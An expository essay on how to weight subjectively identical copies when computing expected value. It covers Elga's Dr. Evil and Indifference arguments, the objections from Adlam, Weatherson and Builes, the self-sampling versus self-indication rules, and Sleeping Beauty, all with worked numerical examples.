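# Expected value over many copies of an agent: which prior, if any, can ground it

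## Why does an expected value over copies need a prior?

Decision theory's standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to pick the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Applying this rule is harder when an agent has copies. A copy here is any instance of the agent, original or simulated, that cannot tell from its own experience which instance it is. Such an agent may know a great deal about the world and still not know whose reward its act will earn. To compute an expected value, it needs a second set of weights besides the probabilities of outcomes, spread over the copies. These weights represent self-locating belief, which is belief about who, where or when one is, rather than about what the world contains. Philosophers disagree about where the weights could come from, or whether anything could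 supply them at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the ordinary rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Taking it is worth 5 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. So taking it has an expected value of 5, leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take it. If the probability of rain were 0.4, leaving it would have an expected value of 6 and the walker should leave it, even though the value of each outcome is the same. The choice therefore depends on the probabilities as well as the values of the outcomes, and for rain, a forecaster can supply the probabilities.

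### Worlds with a marked center

In philosophy, a possible world is a way things could be, specified in every detail. Uncertainty about the weather, for example, is uncertainty about which possible world is actual. An agent's prior over worlds is the set of probabilities it gives these worlds before asking which copy it is.

An agent can know every fact about the world and still not know which individual in it they are. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, imagined two gods with such knowledge. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. Each would learn something by finding out, even though he already knows every fact about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) relays a metaphor that compares this situation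 to having a complete map without a "you are here" arrow.

Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* defines a centered world as a possible world together with a designated individual and a designated time. Lewis credits the idea to W. V. Quine, who had considered a cat chased by a dog. If a world contains many similar cats, one safe on a roof and another in the dog's jaws, we can't say whether it is the world the cat wants or the one it fears until we specify which of them is the cat in question.

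Lewis thought "very little" would happen to decision theory if it assigned probabilities and values to centered worlds instead of worlds. This was a bit optimistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the usual updating rule never lets an agent lose a certainty, but someone who is certain at 11:30 that it is not yet noon should lose that certainty after noon. An agent also needs prior probabilities before it can update them, and one of Lewis's own cases shows how much can depend on them.

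Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac whom Lewis borrows from the philosopher John Perry, is lost in a library. He knows he is in either the Stanford library, where the way out is down, or the Widener library, where the way out is up. He has also read that an amnesiac is lost in each. Let p be his probability of being the one at Stanford. Going down gets him out with probability p and going up with probability 1 − p, so he should go down exactly when p is more than one half. Both amnesiacs are in the same world, so he can't find p in books about that world, however many he reads.

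### The formula

The general rule for an act a is:

V(a) = Σ_w P(w) × [ Σ_i m_w(i) × R_w(i, a) ]

The outer sum runs over possible worlds, and P(w) is the prior probability of world w. The inner sum runs over the copies in that world. R_w(i, a) is the reward copy i gets in world w by doing a, and m_w(i) is the weight of copy i. Within each world, the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. If every world contains a single copy, that copy has weight 1 and the formula reduces to the umbrella calculation.

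An agent with a full description of w can count the copies and read off what each would earn by each act, because these are facts about w, but it cannot read off m_w. Two agents could agree on every physical fact about w, including the wiring of every computer that runs a simulation, and still use different copy weights without either being wrong about w.

Anyone who thinks there is a correct way to set the weights has to state it as a further principle. *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014) states one, equal weighting, the rule that subjectively identical copies in the same world get the same weight. As stated there, the rule governs a conditional credence, namely how confident to be about which copy one is, given that one lives in a universe with a certain number of copies. How confident to be that one lives in that universe is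 a separate input. In *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, Dorr and Arntzenius (2016) start instead from prior probabilities for qualitative facts, meaning facts about what the world contains, and derive self-locating probabilities by adding a principle they call Proportion. It says that the prior probability of having some property, given a hypothesis about the world, should equal the share of all observers' time that one would expect the property to take up if the hypothesis were true. When total observer time is finite, the qualitative priors determine the self-locating probabilities once Proportion is added, but not without it.

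An agent needs a prior over its copies because experience cannot teach it how to weight copies that have the same experiences. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of its credences in two hypotheses after seeing some evidence equals the ratio beforehand times the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses gave to that evidence. Suppose the hypotheses are "I am copy i" and "I am copy j", in a world where both copies have exactly the same experiences. Each hypothesis gives those experiences probability 1, so the ratio of probabilities is 1 and the ratio of credences doesn't change. The weights therefore can't come from the evidence, and in this sense they are a prior. The agent need not have held them at some earlier moment. Dorr and Arntzenius treat priors as a way of representing how a rational person's beliefs depend on evidence, without claiming that the priors came first in time or exist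 anywhere in the head.

### Refuse or comply

In Elga's paper, Dr. Evil is safe in a battlestation on the moon and about to destroy the Earth when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force. The Force has made a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation. The duplicate's experiences match his at every moment, so the duplicate is reading the same message. Unless the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will torture him. Whether someone reading the message should surrender depends on how much weight he gives to the possibility that he is the duplicate. Elga first argues that he should be uncertain which of the two he is, then treats how he should divide his confidence as a separate question and answers it with equal weighting.

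Numbers make the dependence exact. Let there be one original and 99 simulated copies, all subjectively identical, each facing a demand that it can refuse or comply with. Each is rewarded only for its own act, on these terms:

| | Reward to the original | Reward to each simulated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 100 | 0 |
| Comply | 0 | 10 |

The agent knows all of this, so there is only one world to consider, P(w) is 1, and the outer sum drops out. If the original has weight p, the simulated copies share the remaining 1 − p. How they divide it doesn't matter, since they all face the same rewards. Refusing is then worth 100p and complying is worth 10(1 − p), so refusing is better when p is greater than 1/11, or about 0.09.

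Under equal weights, p is 1/100, so refusing is worth 1, complying is worth 9.9, and the agent should comply. If the original instead has 100 times the weight of each simulated copy, p is 100/199, so refusing is worth about 50.3, complying is worth about 5, and the agent should refuse. The agent's evidence and the rewards are the same in both cases. If the simulated copies all weigh the same, refusing is better when the original weighs more than 9.9 times as much as one of them.

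An agent that takes the average over its copies has already chosen weights, because an average weights every copy equally. If all hundred refuse, they collect 100 in total, an average of 1; if all hundred comply, they collect 990, an average of 9.9. These figures are facts about the world, but dividing a total by 100 is the same as multiplying each copy's reward by 1/100. An agent that looks only at what the original gets is also computing a weighted average, with p set to 1. Using totals instead of averages doesn't change how the options compare, because it multiplies both by 100.

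*Against Self-Location* (Adlam 2024) identifies this easily missed step in published arguments by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and John Leslie. Bostrom defends a certain credence for prisoners in a dungeon because 90% of them will win their bets if they all follow it. Leslie defends one in another thought experiment because the opposite bet, if everybody made it, would leave five thousand losers and only three winners. Both assume that the goal is to maximize total winnings across everybody, which Adlam finds odd, since people who bet usually want to win themselves. An agent that cannot tell which copy it is has no way to favor itself, but it doesn't have to maximize the total. It can still follow a strategy that does best by a weighted sum in which the copies count unequally, and refusing in the case above is such a strategy. Adlam goes on to interpret copy weights as caring weights, which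 represent how much the agent values each copy's reward. Equal weights may be right, but calling the result an "average" doesn't justify them.

The agent needs both distributions once it is unsure whether anybody ran the simulations. Let q be the probability of the world with 100 copies and 1 − q the probability of the world with only the original. Refusing is worth 100(1 − q) + 100pq, and complying is worth 10q(1 − p). With equal weights inside the larger world, complying is better only if q is above roughly 0.92. With p at 100/199, refusing is better in both worlds, whatever the value of q. Holding q fixed is itself a choice, because the self-sampling and self-indication rules differ on whether the larger world should gain probability for containing more observers whom the agent might be.

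### Not knowing which copy, and not knowing which world

Much of what looks like uncertainty about one's place doesn't require weights over copies. Adlam gives the example of waking up on a day without an alarm and not knowing what time it is. In every possible world, Adlam wakes at exactly one time that morning, so waking at six and waking at seven belong to two different worlds, and the prior over worlds already covers them. Adlam calls this superficial self-location. A process in the body determines when the sleeper wakes, and someone else who knew enough about the sleeper could assign the same probabilities.

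Random assignment works the same way. In a case from Dorr and Arntzenius, you and 20 friends have booked all the rooms of a 21-room hotel. You remember reading either that 20 of the rooms are red or that only one is, but you can't remember which, and you think the two equally likely. Everybody picks a room at random, and yours is red. Your chance of getting a red room was 20/21 if the hotel has 20 of them and 1/21 if it has only one, so your credence that it has 20 should rise from 1/2 to 20/21. Those two chances come from the random picking, which put you in one room but could have put you in another.

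Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* provides a duplication case for comparison. While you sleep, experimenters make seven duplicates of you, dye each one's hair a different color of the rainbow and destroy your original body. Each duplicate wakes and, before finding a mirror, wonders what color its hair is. All seven are in the same world. Even if a duplicate knew every fact about that world, including which bed the red-haired one is lying in, it could still ask "which of these am I?" Adlam calls this pure self-location. No process placed you in one of the seven bodies, and there are no physical facts to add beyond those bodies and their histories.

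Repeating the experiment doesn't help either. If we draw lots ten thousand times to put one person in one of a hundred rooms, she will land in the first room about a hundred times, which bears out the probability of 1/100. But every run of the refuse-or-comply case contains one original and 99 simulated copies, so to get a frequency we would have to follow somebody from run to run. If we follow "the original", she is the original every time. Adlam argues that following "me" only ever gives one result to record, because an observer who could be tracked across runs could be identified without saying which copy she is, and the case would no longer be one of pure self-location.

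A small change can turn one kind of case into the other. Adlam imagines two copies, one with blue hair and one with green. If one of the dyes makes the eyes sting, the copy with sore eyes can ask whether the stinging dye is the blue one, which is a question about the world that a chemist could answer. Adlam points out that Bostrom makes this kind of switch without saying so, in an argument that identifies a brain by its recent states and then asks for the probability that the brain so described is the one with a certain label. In the refuse-or-comply case, no such description is available. We can describe a copy as "the original", but then the probability that it is the original is already 1.

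Ordinary probabilities can therefore fix P(w) without fixing m_w. Adlam allows that there may be a rationally compelling way to spread credence over whole worlds, but denies that there is one for dividing a world's share among the centers inside it. *Against Many Worlds* (2026), which is mainly about probability in quantum mechanics, similarly claims that one cannot derive self-locating credences directly from the structure of the physical world, and that the difficulty resembles the old problem of justifying any particular starting distribution. Dorr and Arntzenius are more hopeful and think some priors are better than others, but they too have to add a principle to get from the world to the weights.

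Adlam also guesses at why the gap is so easy to overlook. Nearly all the self-locating uncertainty that people meet in daily life is superficial, most of it about what time it is, and in those cases the probabilities do come from the world. Someone who has only dealt with clocks and lotteries will expect the world to provide probabilities for a hundred copies too.

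## Should identical copies get equal weight?

Elga bases the best-known defense of equal weighting on Dr. Evil's predicament. Elga calls the rule Indifference and states it as "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Centered worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and feel the same from the inside.

Indifference applies only to predicaments within a single world. Elga calls it absurd to extend the principle to every pair of predicaments that feel the same. You would then have to be as confident that you are a brain in a vat, in some other possible world where a machine feeds it your present experiences, as that you are who you seem to be. Indifference lets you dismiss that brain because your prior can give its world very little probability, but it is harder to dismiss a brain that you believe exists down the hall. Hartry Field used to tell a story about a maintenance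 man who, while dusting brains in vats, notices that the program supplying their experiences is labelled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is sure that very many of the brains are in states just like his own, then under Indifference he should be confident that he is one of them.

Dr. Evil might object that he remembers being Dr. Evil. Elga answers with the case of O'Leary, who is locked in the trunk of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by 2:00 he will have forgotten the first awakening. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier awakening, but he wouldn't remember one at 2:00 either, so he can't tell the hour from memory. Similarly, Dr. Evil and the duplicate both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, and one of them is wrong. Each can trust his memories about what happened to Dr. Evil, but not about whether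 it happened to *him*. This shows that Dr. Evil should be unsure who he is, but not yet that he should assign a probability of one half to being Dr. Evil.

### The argument from a coin

To get the number, Elga switches to the case of a man named Al. Al knows that while he sleeps, researchers will make a duplicate of him in a duplicate environment, and that the next morning both will wake in states that neither can tell apart. Let x be his credence, on waking, that he is Al.

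Now suppose the researchers also toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. They make the duplicate however it lands, so the coin has no bearing on who Al is, and x should be the same as before. Elga adds the coin because we know what Al should think about coins. The argument has three premises:

1. On waking, Al's credence in heads should be 10%. He knew the chance before he slept and has learned nothing about the toss.
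2. His credence in heads, given that he is Al, should also be 10%, because the duplication happens in the same way on either result.
3. His credence in heads, given that *either* the coin landed heads and he is Al *or* it landed tails and he is the duplicate, should also be 10%.

By the first two premises, the coin and Al's identity are independent, so his credences in the four possibilities are:

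| | I am Al | I am the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.1x | 0.1(1 − x) |
| Tails | 0.9x | 0.9(1 − x) |

The condition in the third premise keeps only the top left and bottom right cells. So the premise amounts to this equation:

0.1x / [0.1x + 0.9(1 − x)] = 0.1

Its only solution is x = 1/2. Elga's own derivation reaches the same result from the same premises in more steps. Any chance other than 0 or 1 would give the same answer as the 10%.

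Elga admits that the third premise is the controversial one, and defends it with another case in which the researchers let only one of the pair wake up. If the coin lands heads, Al wakes and the duplicate goes into a coma. If it lands tails, the reverse happens. Whoever wakes knows that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate, which is the condition in the third premise. Elga thinks this person should still be 10% confident in heads. Someone who trusted his memories of being Al would conclude on waking that the coin had landed heads, but he would conclude this whichever way it had landed.

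Elga offers an intermediate case for readers who doubt that the coma case has much bearing on the third premise. Both men wake, and five minutes later the researchers put one of them into a coma, with the coin toss determining which. The man still awake has learned that the condition holds and should update on it. Shortening the delay to thirty seconds shouldn't change his credence in heads, and removing the delay gives the original coma case.

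The argument extends to larger groups by taking copies two at a time. Given that you are one of two particular copies, you should be equally confident of being either. Applied to every pair in the refuse-or-comply case, this gives each of the hundred copies a weight of 1/100.

### Where the argument might break

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, accept the first two premises and the link between the coma case and the third, but they argue that Elga's assumption of a 10% credence in heads in the coma case is circular. If Al uses unequal weights and wakes up 90% confident that he is Al, the left side of the equation is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09), so in the coma case he should be 50% confident in heads. If he gives the original 100 times the weight of the duplicate, he should be about 92% confident. His credence stays at 10% only if he began with equal weights,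 which is what Elga set out to prove.

Azhar and colleagues argue that Al both loses and gains relevant information overnight. He is no longer certain that he is Al, and he learns that his identity now matches the result of the toss. They still consider equal weights a reasonable default for someone with no reason to prefer either answer. They object that Elga claimed more than that, and that others accepted his claim. They quote Carroll and Sebens, whose work on quantum probability builds on Elga's principle, as saying that Elga derived it from "seemingly innocuous principles of rational reasoning".

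Elga replied to them by email that the argument isn't circular if the third premise is plausible to someone not already committed to equal weights. They agreed, but said they don't find it independently plausible. There is a case for it, though. In the coma case exactly one person wakes on each run, so if the researchers ran it ten thousand times, about a thousand of the awakenings would follow heads. A policy of waking up 50% confident in heads would be badly miscalibrated, and Al could work this out the night before. This reasoning doesn't compare two people in the same world, because only one person is awake on each run. Al could still insist that his own awakening isn't typical, but he would have to say why.

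Adlam accepts the 10% in the coma case but rejects the inference from it back to the case where both men wake. In the coma case, the two people who might wake belong to different possible worlds, one where the coin landed heads and one where it landed tails, so the uncertainty is only superficially about who one is. When both men wake, there is also purely self-locating uncertainty within each world. If Al may divide his credence between being Al and being the duplicate however he likes, the ratio in the equation has no fixed value, so nothing can require it to be 10%. Elga assumes that a credence in heads *given* some condition is the credence you should have after learning that condition. Adlam replies that this is an interpretation of conditional probability, not its definition, and that it fails here.

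This reply has a drawback in the case with the five-minute delay. If Al is 90% confident that he is Al, then four minutes after waking his credence in heads given the condition is 50%. Two minutes later he has learned only that the condition holds, yet on Adlam's view his credence in heads should now be 10%. Adlam can accept this jump, having already said that no way of updating pure self-locating credences is rationally compelling. Someone who finds the jump harder to believe than equal weights has a reason to side with Elga. Adlam does allow that the argument succeeds in a more limited way, as an account of how people naturally reason in unfamiliar cases.

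A third way out is to deny that Al should have any precise credence in heads when he wakes in the coma case. Weatherson (2005) takes this position in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* because he thinks ignorance about who you are doesn't warrant an exact credence. He points out that having no reason to raise or lower a credence isn't a reason to keep it the same. He also notes that Al wakes to particular colors, pains and passing thoughts, and doesn't know that these are independent of whether he is Al. This second point is hard to square with Elga's setup, in which the duplicate would have woken to the same experiences.

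### Infinite copies and disputed evidence

Weatherson also argues that equal weighting leads to incoherence, whatever the arguments for it. In the example, Dr. Evil tells Morgan that he has made infinitely many duplicates of her and written a serial number on each one's leg in invisible ink. If every serial number gets the same positive credence, however small, the total exceeds 1, so each must get 0. But Morgan is certain that she has some number, and infinitely many zeros add to 0. To keep equal weights, she has to give up countable additivity, the axiom that lets one add the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities, as one does for a finite list.

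Dr. Evil then adds that all the duplicates are immortal and that he erases their memories every fifty years, writing the number of erasures on the other leg. Morgan wonders whether her serial number is at least as large as her number of erasures. If her serial number is 57, only 58 possible numbers of erasures would make the answer yes, while infinitely many would make it no, so she should be certain that it is no. The same is true of every other serial number. But if she starts from any number of erasures, the same reasoning makes her certain that the answer is yes.

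This isn't quite a contradiction, because once Morgan has given up countable additivity, she no longer has to accept the rule that she should already be certain of anything she would be certain of whichever serial number she learned. Weatherson finds that rule more plausible than Elga's principle. In *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024), Builes prefers to keep equal weighting and drop countable additivity, which other puzzles about infinity already put in doubt. As a fallback, Builes suggests applying equal weighting only when a world contains finitely many copies.

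The fallback handles Morgan's case but not Weatherson's other case, Odysseus. Dr. Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise he releases him for the time being, makes two duplicates and rolls once for both of them. He keeps going, making two duplicates of each member of the last batch, until he rolls a six and tortures the current batch. Each batch faces a one in six chance of torture, but the last batch always contains more than half of all the Odysseuses, since it is 1 of 1, or 2 of 3, or 4 of 7, and so on. Under equal weighting, an Odysseus who learned the total number would always put his chance of torture above one half, but if he learned his serial number instead, he would put it at one in six. Odysseus can't reconcile these two estimates and keep countable additivity, even though every outcome with a positive chance leaves a finite number of Odysseuses.

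Equal weighting isn't necessarily the problem. Odysseus could instead doubt that someone who knows his serial number should put his chance of torture at one in six. The rules for cases where the number of copies varies give different answers to questions of this kind.

Weatherson's objection about evidence applies even to two copies. Elga assumes that people whose experiences feel the same have the same evidence. Philosophers who follow Timothy Williamson deny this, because they think your evidence depends on what you know. If an ordinary woman knows that she has hands, her evidence rules out being a brain in a vat, even if her world contains a brain whose experiences feel exactly like hers. She then has no reason to divide her credence between being the woman and being the brain.

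Builes answers by removing the feel of experience from the principle. His version, Center Indifference, applies to any two centers in the same world that are compatible with one's evidence, whatever counts as evidence. This saves the principle but makes it less useful. In the refuse-or-comply case, an original who knows by looking that the room is real would have evidence that rules out all 99 simulated copies, and could give itself a weight of 1 without violating Center Indifference. A simulated copy would lack that knowledge and would not be entitled to the same weight. So anyone who wants equal weights for all hundred still has to defend Elga's view of evidence.

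### Two arguments without a coin

Builes also has arguments that don't depend on Al's coin. In one, two duplicate people are in separate, indistinguishable rooms, and each has to decide how confident to be that they are in the first room. Builes grants that 0.281 would be a consistent answer, but finds any answer other than 1/2 arbitrary.

The usual reasons to prefer one hypothesis to another are that it is simpler or that it explains more. Here the two hypotheses describe the same world in every detail and differ only over which person in it is you. Even if one room were simpler than the other, someone is in it either way. Builes sees no reason why the theory that your twin is in the simpler room should be more complex than the theory that you are.

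Adlam agrees that no reason favors either room but draws a different conclusion. With a fair die, we have reasons for equal credences because the sides are alike and the throw favors none of them, and we would have reasons for unequal credences if the die were loaded. With the two rooms, no process put you in one rather than the other, so no reason of this kind could have favored either. Adlam thinks it unclear whether we should respond to the absence of all possible reasons as we do to reasons that happen to balance, since their absence may leave us free to choose our credences.

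Adlam seems right that a lack of reasons doesn't by itself require equal weights. But equal weights have one advantage. Someone who must assign precise weights to two people can choose 1/2 without singling out either of them, while choosing 0.281 requires a further, unsupported choice. This advantage holds only if it is clear that there are two things to weigh.

The other argument for equal weights is that unequal weights make the twins disagree. Suppose you lean toward thinking you are in the first room. Your twin has the same evidence and leaning, so they also expect to be in the first room. If the person in the second room is about to be tortured, each of you thinks the other is probably the victim. Builes finds this disagreement strange between two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. With equal weights, the twins agree that each is equally likely to be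 tortured.

Adlam answers that such a disagreement shows a mistake only if there is a uniquely rational way to set the weights, which is the point at issue. If agents are free to choose their weights, two of them can differ without either being wrong. If the weights are caring weights, the twins don't disagree, since both care more about what happens in the first room.

Unequal weights can also conflict with the ordinary treatment of chances, a problem Azhar and colleagues don't discuss. In a 2026 draft, *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues look for an alternative to equal weighting. They worry that someone with good scientific evidence for a universe full of hallucinating duplicates would have to either reject the science or believe that they too are hallucinating. They find the conflict when they examine a rule that gives less weight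 to people who are massively deceived than to others in the same world.

In their example, a person in a green room on Monday sees things as they are and dies at the end of the day. Somebody then tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, a new person appears on Tuesday in a white room under green light and wrongly takes the room to be green. If it lands tails, the new person appears in a room that really is green. Nobody else ever exists. Suppose a deceived person gets a tenth of the weight of an undeceived one in the same world. If someone who knows it is Monday should be 50% confident that the coin will land heads, the overall probability of heads is 1.1/3.1, or about 35%. If we instead fix the overall probability at 50%, someone who learns it is Monday should be about 65% confident that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads.

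With equal weights, both figures are 50%. This supports Elga without relying on the coma case, but only because heads and tails lead to the same number of people. When the coin also decides how many people there are, equal weighting leads to the same clash. Dogramaci and colleagues note this when comparing their example with the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once or twice depending on a coin.

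### What counts as one copy?

"Equal weight for each" has no definite meaning until we specify what to count. This is a case of Bertrand's paradox, in which a rule that gives equal credence to every possibility gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. For example, if we divide a die roll into "1" and "not 1", the rule gives rolling a 1 a probability of 1/2, but if we divide it into the six sides, the rule gives 1/6.

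In Adlam's example, someone drops a needle on a floor made of boards, and we want to know the probability that it lands across a crack. We could spread our credence evenly over the angles at which the needle might lie, or over the distances it might span at right angles to the cracks. If the needle is as long as the boards are wide, the first method gives a probability of 2/π, or about 0.64, and the second gives 0.5. The choice between them depends on how the person drops the needle. The first method is right if they pay no attention to the angle, as we can check by dropping the needle many times, but wrong if they aim for the cracks.

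Builes thinks that Center Indifference escapes the paradox because it specifies centers as what to count. Adlam replies that a "Die Principle", which gives equal credence to every side of every die, would specify what to count just as clearly, but would be wrong about loaded dice. We can find out whether a die is loaded by examining the die and the throw, but with copies there is no throw to examine, so nothing can show that counting centers is right.

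Adlam considers weighting copies by mass as a rival to equal weighting. If five copies receive different amounts of food during a year in a coma, they might wake with masses in the ratio 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10. The heaviest would get a weight of 1/5 under equal weighting and 10/18 under weighting by mass. The natural objection to using mass is that only minds matter here. But then the rule depends on how many minds there are, which Adlam doubts anyone can state in purely physical terms. That should be uncomfortable for anyone who thinks minds are nothing over and above physical processes.

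Even without rivals, it isn't always clear how many centers there are. Weatherson's Dakota learns that she is one of a thousand duplicates in a thousand colored cells, which run from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green in steps so small that nobody can tell neighboring cells apart. Under Elga's principle, she should be as confident of being in cell 0 as in cell 1, as confident of being in cell 1 as in cell 2, and so on, so she should be as confident of being in cell 500 as in cell 0. But cell 500 is bright red, and she can see that her walls are green. Weatherson accepts two repairs. Elga could deny that different colors are ever indistinguishable, or could count two predicaments as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same predicaments. The second repair works, but it lets neighboring Dakotas have unequal weights even though they can't tell their cells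 apart.

Time also complicates equal weighting. Elga's centers are people *at times*, so O'Leary, who wakes twice in one night, counts twice. If he had a duplicate who woke only once, in the same state, there would be three centers, and anyone in that state should be 2/3 confident of being O'Leary. Counting each person once would make it 1/2. Builes adds that the count can depend on the metaphysics of time. Suppose three people in all of history share your evidence, one at an earlier time and two at a later time. If past and future people are as real as present ones, all three are in your world and get 1/3 each. If only the present exists, then on one reading of "possible world" no world contains all three, and Center Indifference only requires equal weights for the two who exist together.

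For computer programs, the question is whether running the same program twice makes two copies. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky (2009) asks whether somebody who runs redundantly on three processors gets three times as much weight as somebody who runs on one. He also imagines the Ebborians, creatures with flat, sheet-like brains that split into two thinner sheets when they reproduce. If there are two minds after the split, it is hard to say why the original sheet, which was twice as thick, didn't already count for two.

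These questions can reverse a decision. In the refuse-or-comply case, suppose that the original is a living brain and that the simulated copies are 99 runs of one program, all in the same states. The original should refuse if its weight is above 1/11. Depending on what we count, equal weighting gives:

| What counts as one | Weight of the original | Value of refusing | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
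| Each run of the program | 1/100 | 1 | 9.9 |
| Each processor, with three to a run | 1/298 | 0.3 | 10.0 |
| All identical runs together | 1/2 | 50 | 5 |

So two agents can both accept equal weighting, agree on every physical fact and still make opposite choices.

The first and last rows of the table differ on whether two brains in identical states have one experience between them or one each, which physics doesn't settle. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that there are two experiences, which would rule out the last row. But Bostrom also holds that the number of identical experiences a computer produces can be a fraction if it has unreliable parts or does only some of its work in parallel. A rule that gives equal weight to each experience would then have to give some machines the weight of, say, one and a half copies.

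Counting every run separately also leads to Yudkowsky's recipe for winning a lottery. The lottery is a quantum one, so on the many-worlds view every ticket wins in some branch. You buy a ticket at odds of a billion to one and have your program suspended before the draw. If you win, your computer makes a trillion copies of you, wakes them for ten seconds and then merges them. If you lose, it just wakes you. During those ten seconds, the winning branch has a billionth of the weight of the losing branches but a trillion times as many copies, so this way of counting gives odds of about a thousand to one in favor of seeing that you have won.

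If you should still expect to have won after the merger, then anyone with a spare computer can steer their future experience into the branches they like. When Yudkowsky put the problem to Bostrom, Bostrom suggested that you should expect to find yourself a winner after five seconds and a loser after fifteen. But anyone who has won at five seconds has still won at fifteen, so these expectations don't combine as probabilities should. One could also deny that it makes sense to expect any future experience as one's own, though Yudkowsky can't bring himself to do so.

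Yudkowsky doubts that denying extra weight to identical runs would stop the trick, because the computer could show each of the trillion copies a slightly different scene and have them forget it before they merge. For those ten seconds, the copies would have a trillion different experiences by anyone's count. Only quantum branching avoids the problem, because its splitting and merging leave the total weight unchanged. Yudkowsky doesn't see how to write a similar rule for programs, since the number of processors running a mind can go up or down at any time.

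## What if the number of copies is unknown?

Equal weighting doesn't settle how probable each world should be when some worlds contain more copies than others. Suppose a fair coin toss determines the number of copies in the refuse-or-comply case. If the coin lands heads, only the original exists, and if it lands tails, there are also 99 simulated copies. The agent knows this but can't tell whether it is the original. Under equal weighting, the original has a weight of 1 if the coin landed heads and 1/100 if it landed tails. To combine these weights, the agent has to decide how confident to be in tails, and whether its own existence should affect that confidence.

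### Two rules for comparing worlds

*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2022) states the two main answers exactly. Both answers start from a prior over worlds.

- **Self-sampling.** Divide each world's prior probability evenly among all the centers in it. Set every center that the evidence rules out to zero, then rescale the rest so that they add up to 1.
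- **Self-indication.** Give every center the whole prior probability of its world, without dividing it. Then set to zero and rescale in the same way.

Self-sampling therefore multiplies a world's prior by the *proportion* of its centers that fit the evidence, and self-indication multiplies it by their *number*. In the coin case there is one center if the coin lands heads and there are 100 if it lands tails, and the agent can't rule out any of them:

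| | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, and I am the original | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| Tails, and I am the original | 1/200 | 1/101 |
| Tails, and I am a simulated copy | 99/200 | 99/101 |
| Total probability of being the original | 0.505 | 1/50.5, or about 0.02 |
| Value of refusing | 50.5 | 2.0 |
| Value of complying | 4.95 | 9.8 |

So the agent should refuse under self-sampling and comply under self-indication, even though both rules give equal weights to the copies within each world.

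The disagreement is sharper with other numbers. Let q be the chance of tails and n the number of simulated copies that tails would produce. Under self-sampling, the agent should comply only if q is above 10/11 × (n + 1)/n, so tails must be more than 90% likely however large n is. Under self-indication, it should comply whenever the expected number of simulated copies, nq, is above 10.

The rules also differ when the evidence excludes some centers. In an example from Isaacs and colleagues, three worlds are equally likely. The first contains one person in a black room, the second contains one person in a white room, and the third contains two people in black rooms and one in a white room. If you find yourself in a black room, your confidence that you are in the three-person world should be 2/5 under self-sampling and 2/3 under self-indication.

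Another rule, compartmentalized conditionalization, gives 1/2 here. It treats "I am in a black room" as the same evidence about the world as "someone is in a black room". Isaacs and colleagues reject it because of cases like this one. A fair coin decides what three people see. If it lands heads, one person sees a red light and two see green; if it lands tails, two see red and one sees green. If you see red, you should surely think tails twice as likely as heads. But someone sees red either way, so this rule would leave your credence in tails at 1/2.

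### The null center

Under self-indication, your existence counts as evidence, and evidence has to rule something out. Isaacs and colleagues therefore add a null center to each world, for the possibility that the world is actual but you are not an agent in it. You can then start with a prior over centers and update it in the ordinary way.

Let n(w) be the number of ordinary centers in world w, and N the largest number in any world. The prior probability of being center i, given world w, is then:

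- Self-sampling: Pr(i | w) = 1/n(w)
- Self-indication: Pr(i | w) = 1/N, with whatever remains going to the null center

In the coin case, N is 100. Under self-indication, the original in the heads world gets 1/100 of that world's probability, or 1/200, and the null center gets the other 99/200. The tails world is full, so each of its hundred centers gets 1/200 and its null center gets nothing. When the agent takes into account that it exists, it discards the null centers and has 101 equally likely centers left. Under self-sampling, the null center gets some probability only in worlds that contain nobody.

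This prior is hard to interpret. Isaacs and colleagues concede that it is "a bit mysterious" how to think about the probability that there is exactly one person and it isn't you. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock offered a story in which a random process picks the actual people from a stock of possible ones, so you are more likely to be picked if the world is larger. Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, doubts that this helps. Even if the story were true, it wouldn't cover someone who is unsure what time it is in their own life. And if you can know that you exist without any evidence, your existence can't be evidence for anything else.

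### Sleeping Beauty

Elga made a puzzle called Sleeping Beauty famous in 2000. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday knowing that experimenters will toss a fair coin. They will wake her on Monday whichever way it lands. If it lands tails, they will also erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

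If the awakenings are the only centers, self-sampling gives heads a probability of 1/2. The single heads awakening gets all of the heads world's half, and the two tails awakenings get a quarter each. Self-indication gives heads 1/3, because all three awakenings get the same probability. In terms of null centers, the three awakenings and the heads world's null center each start with 1/4, and Beauty discards the null center when she wakes.

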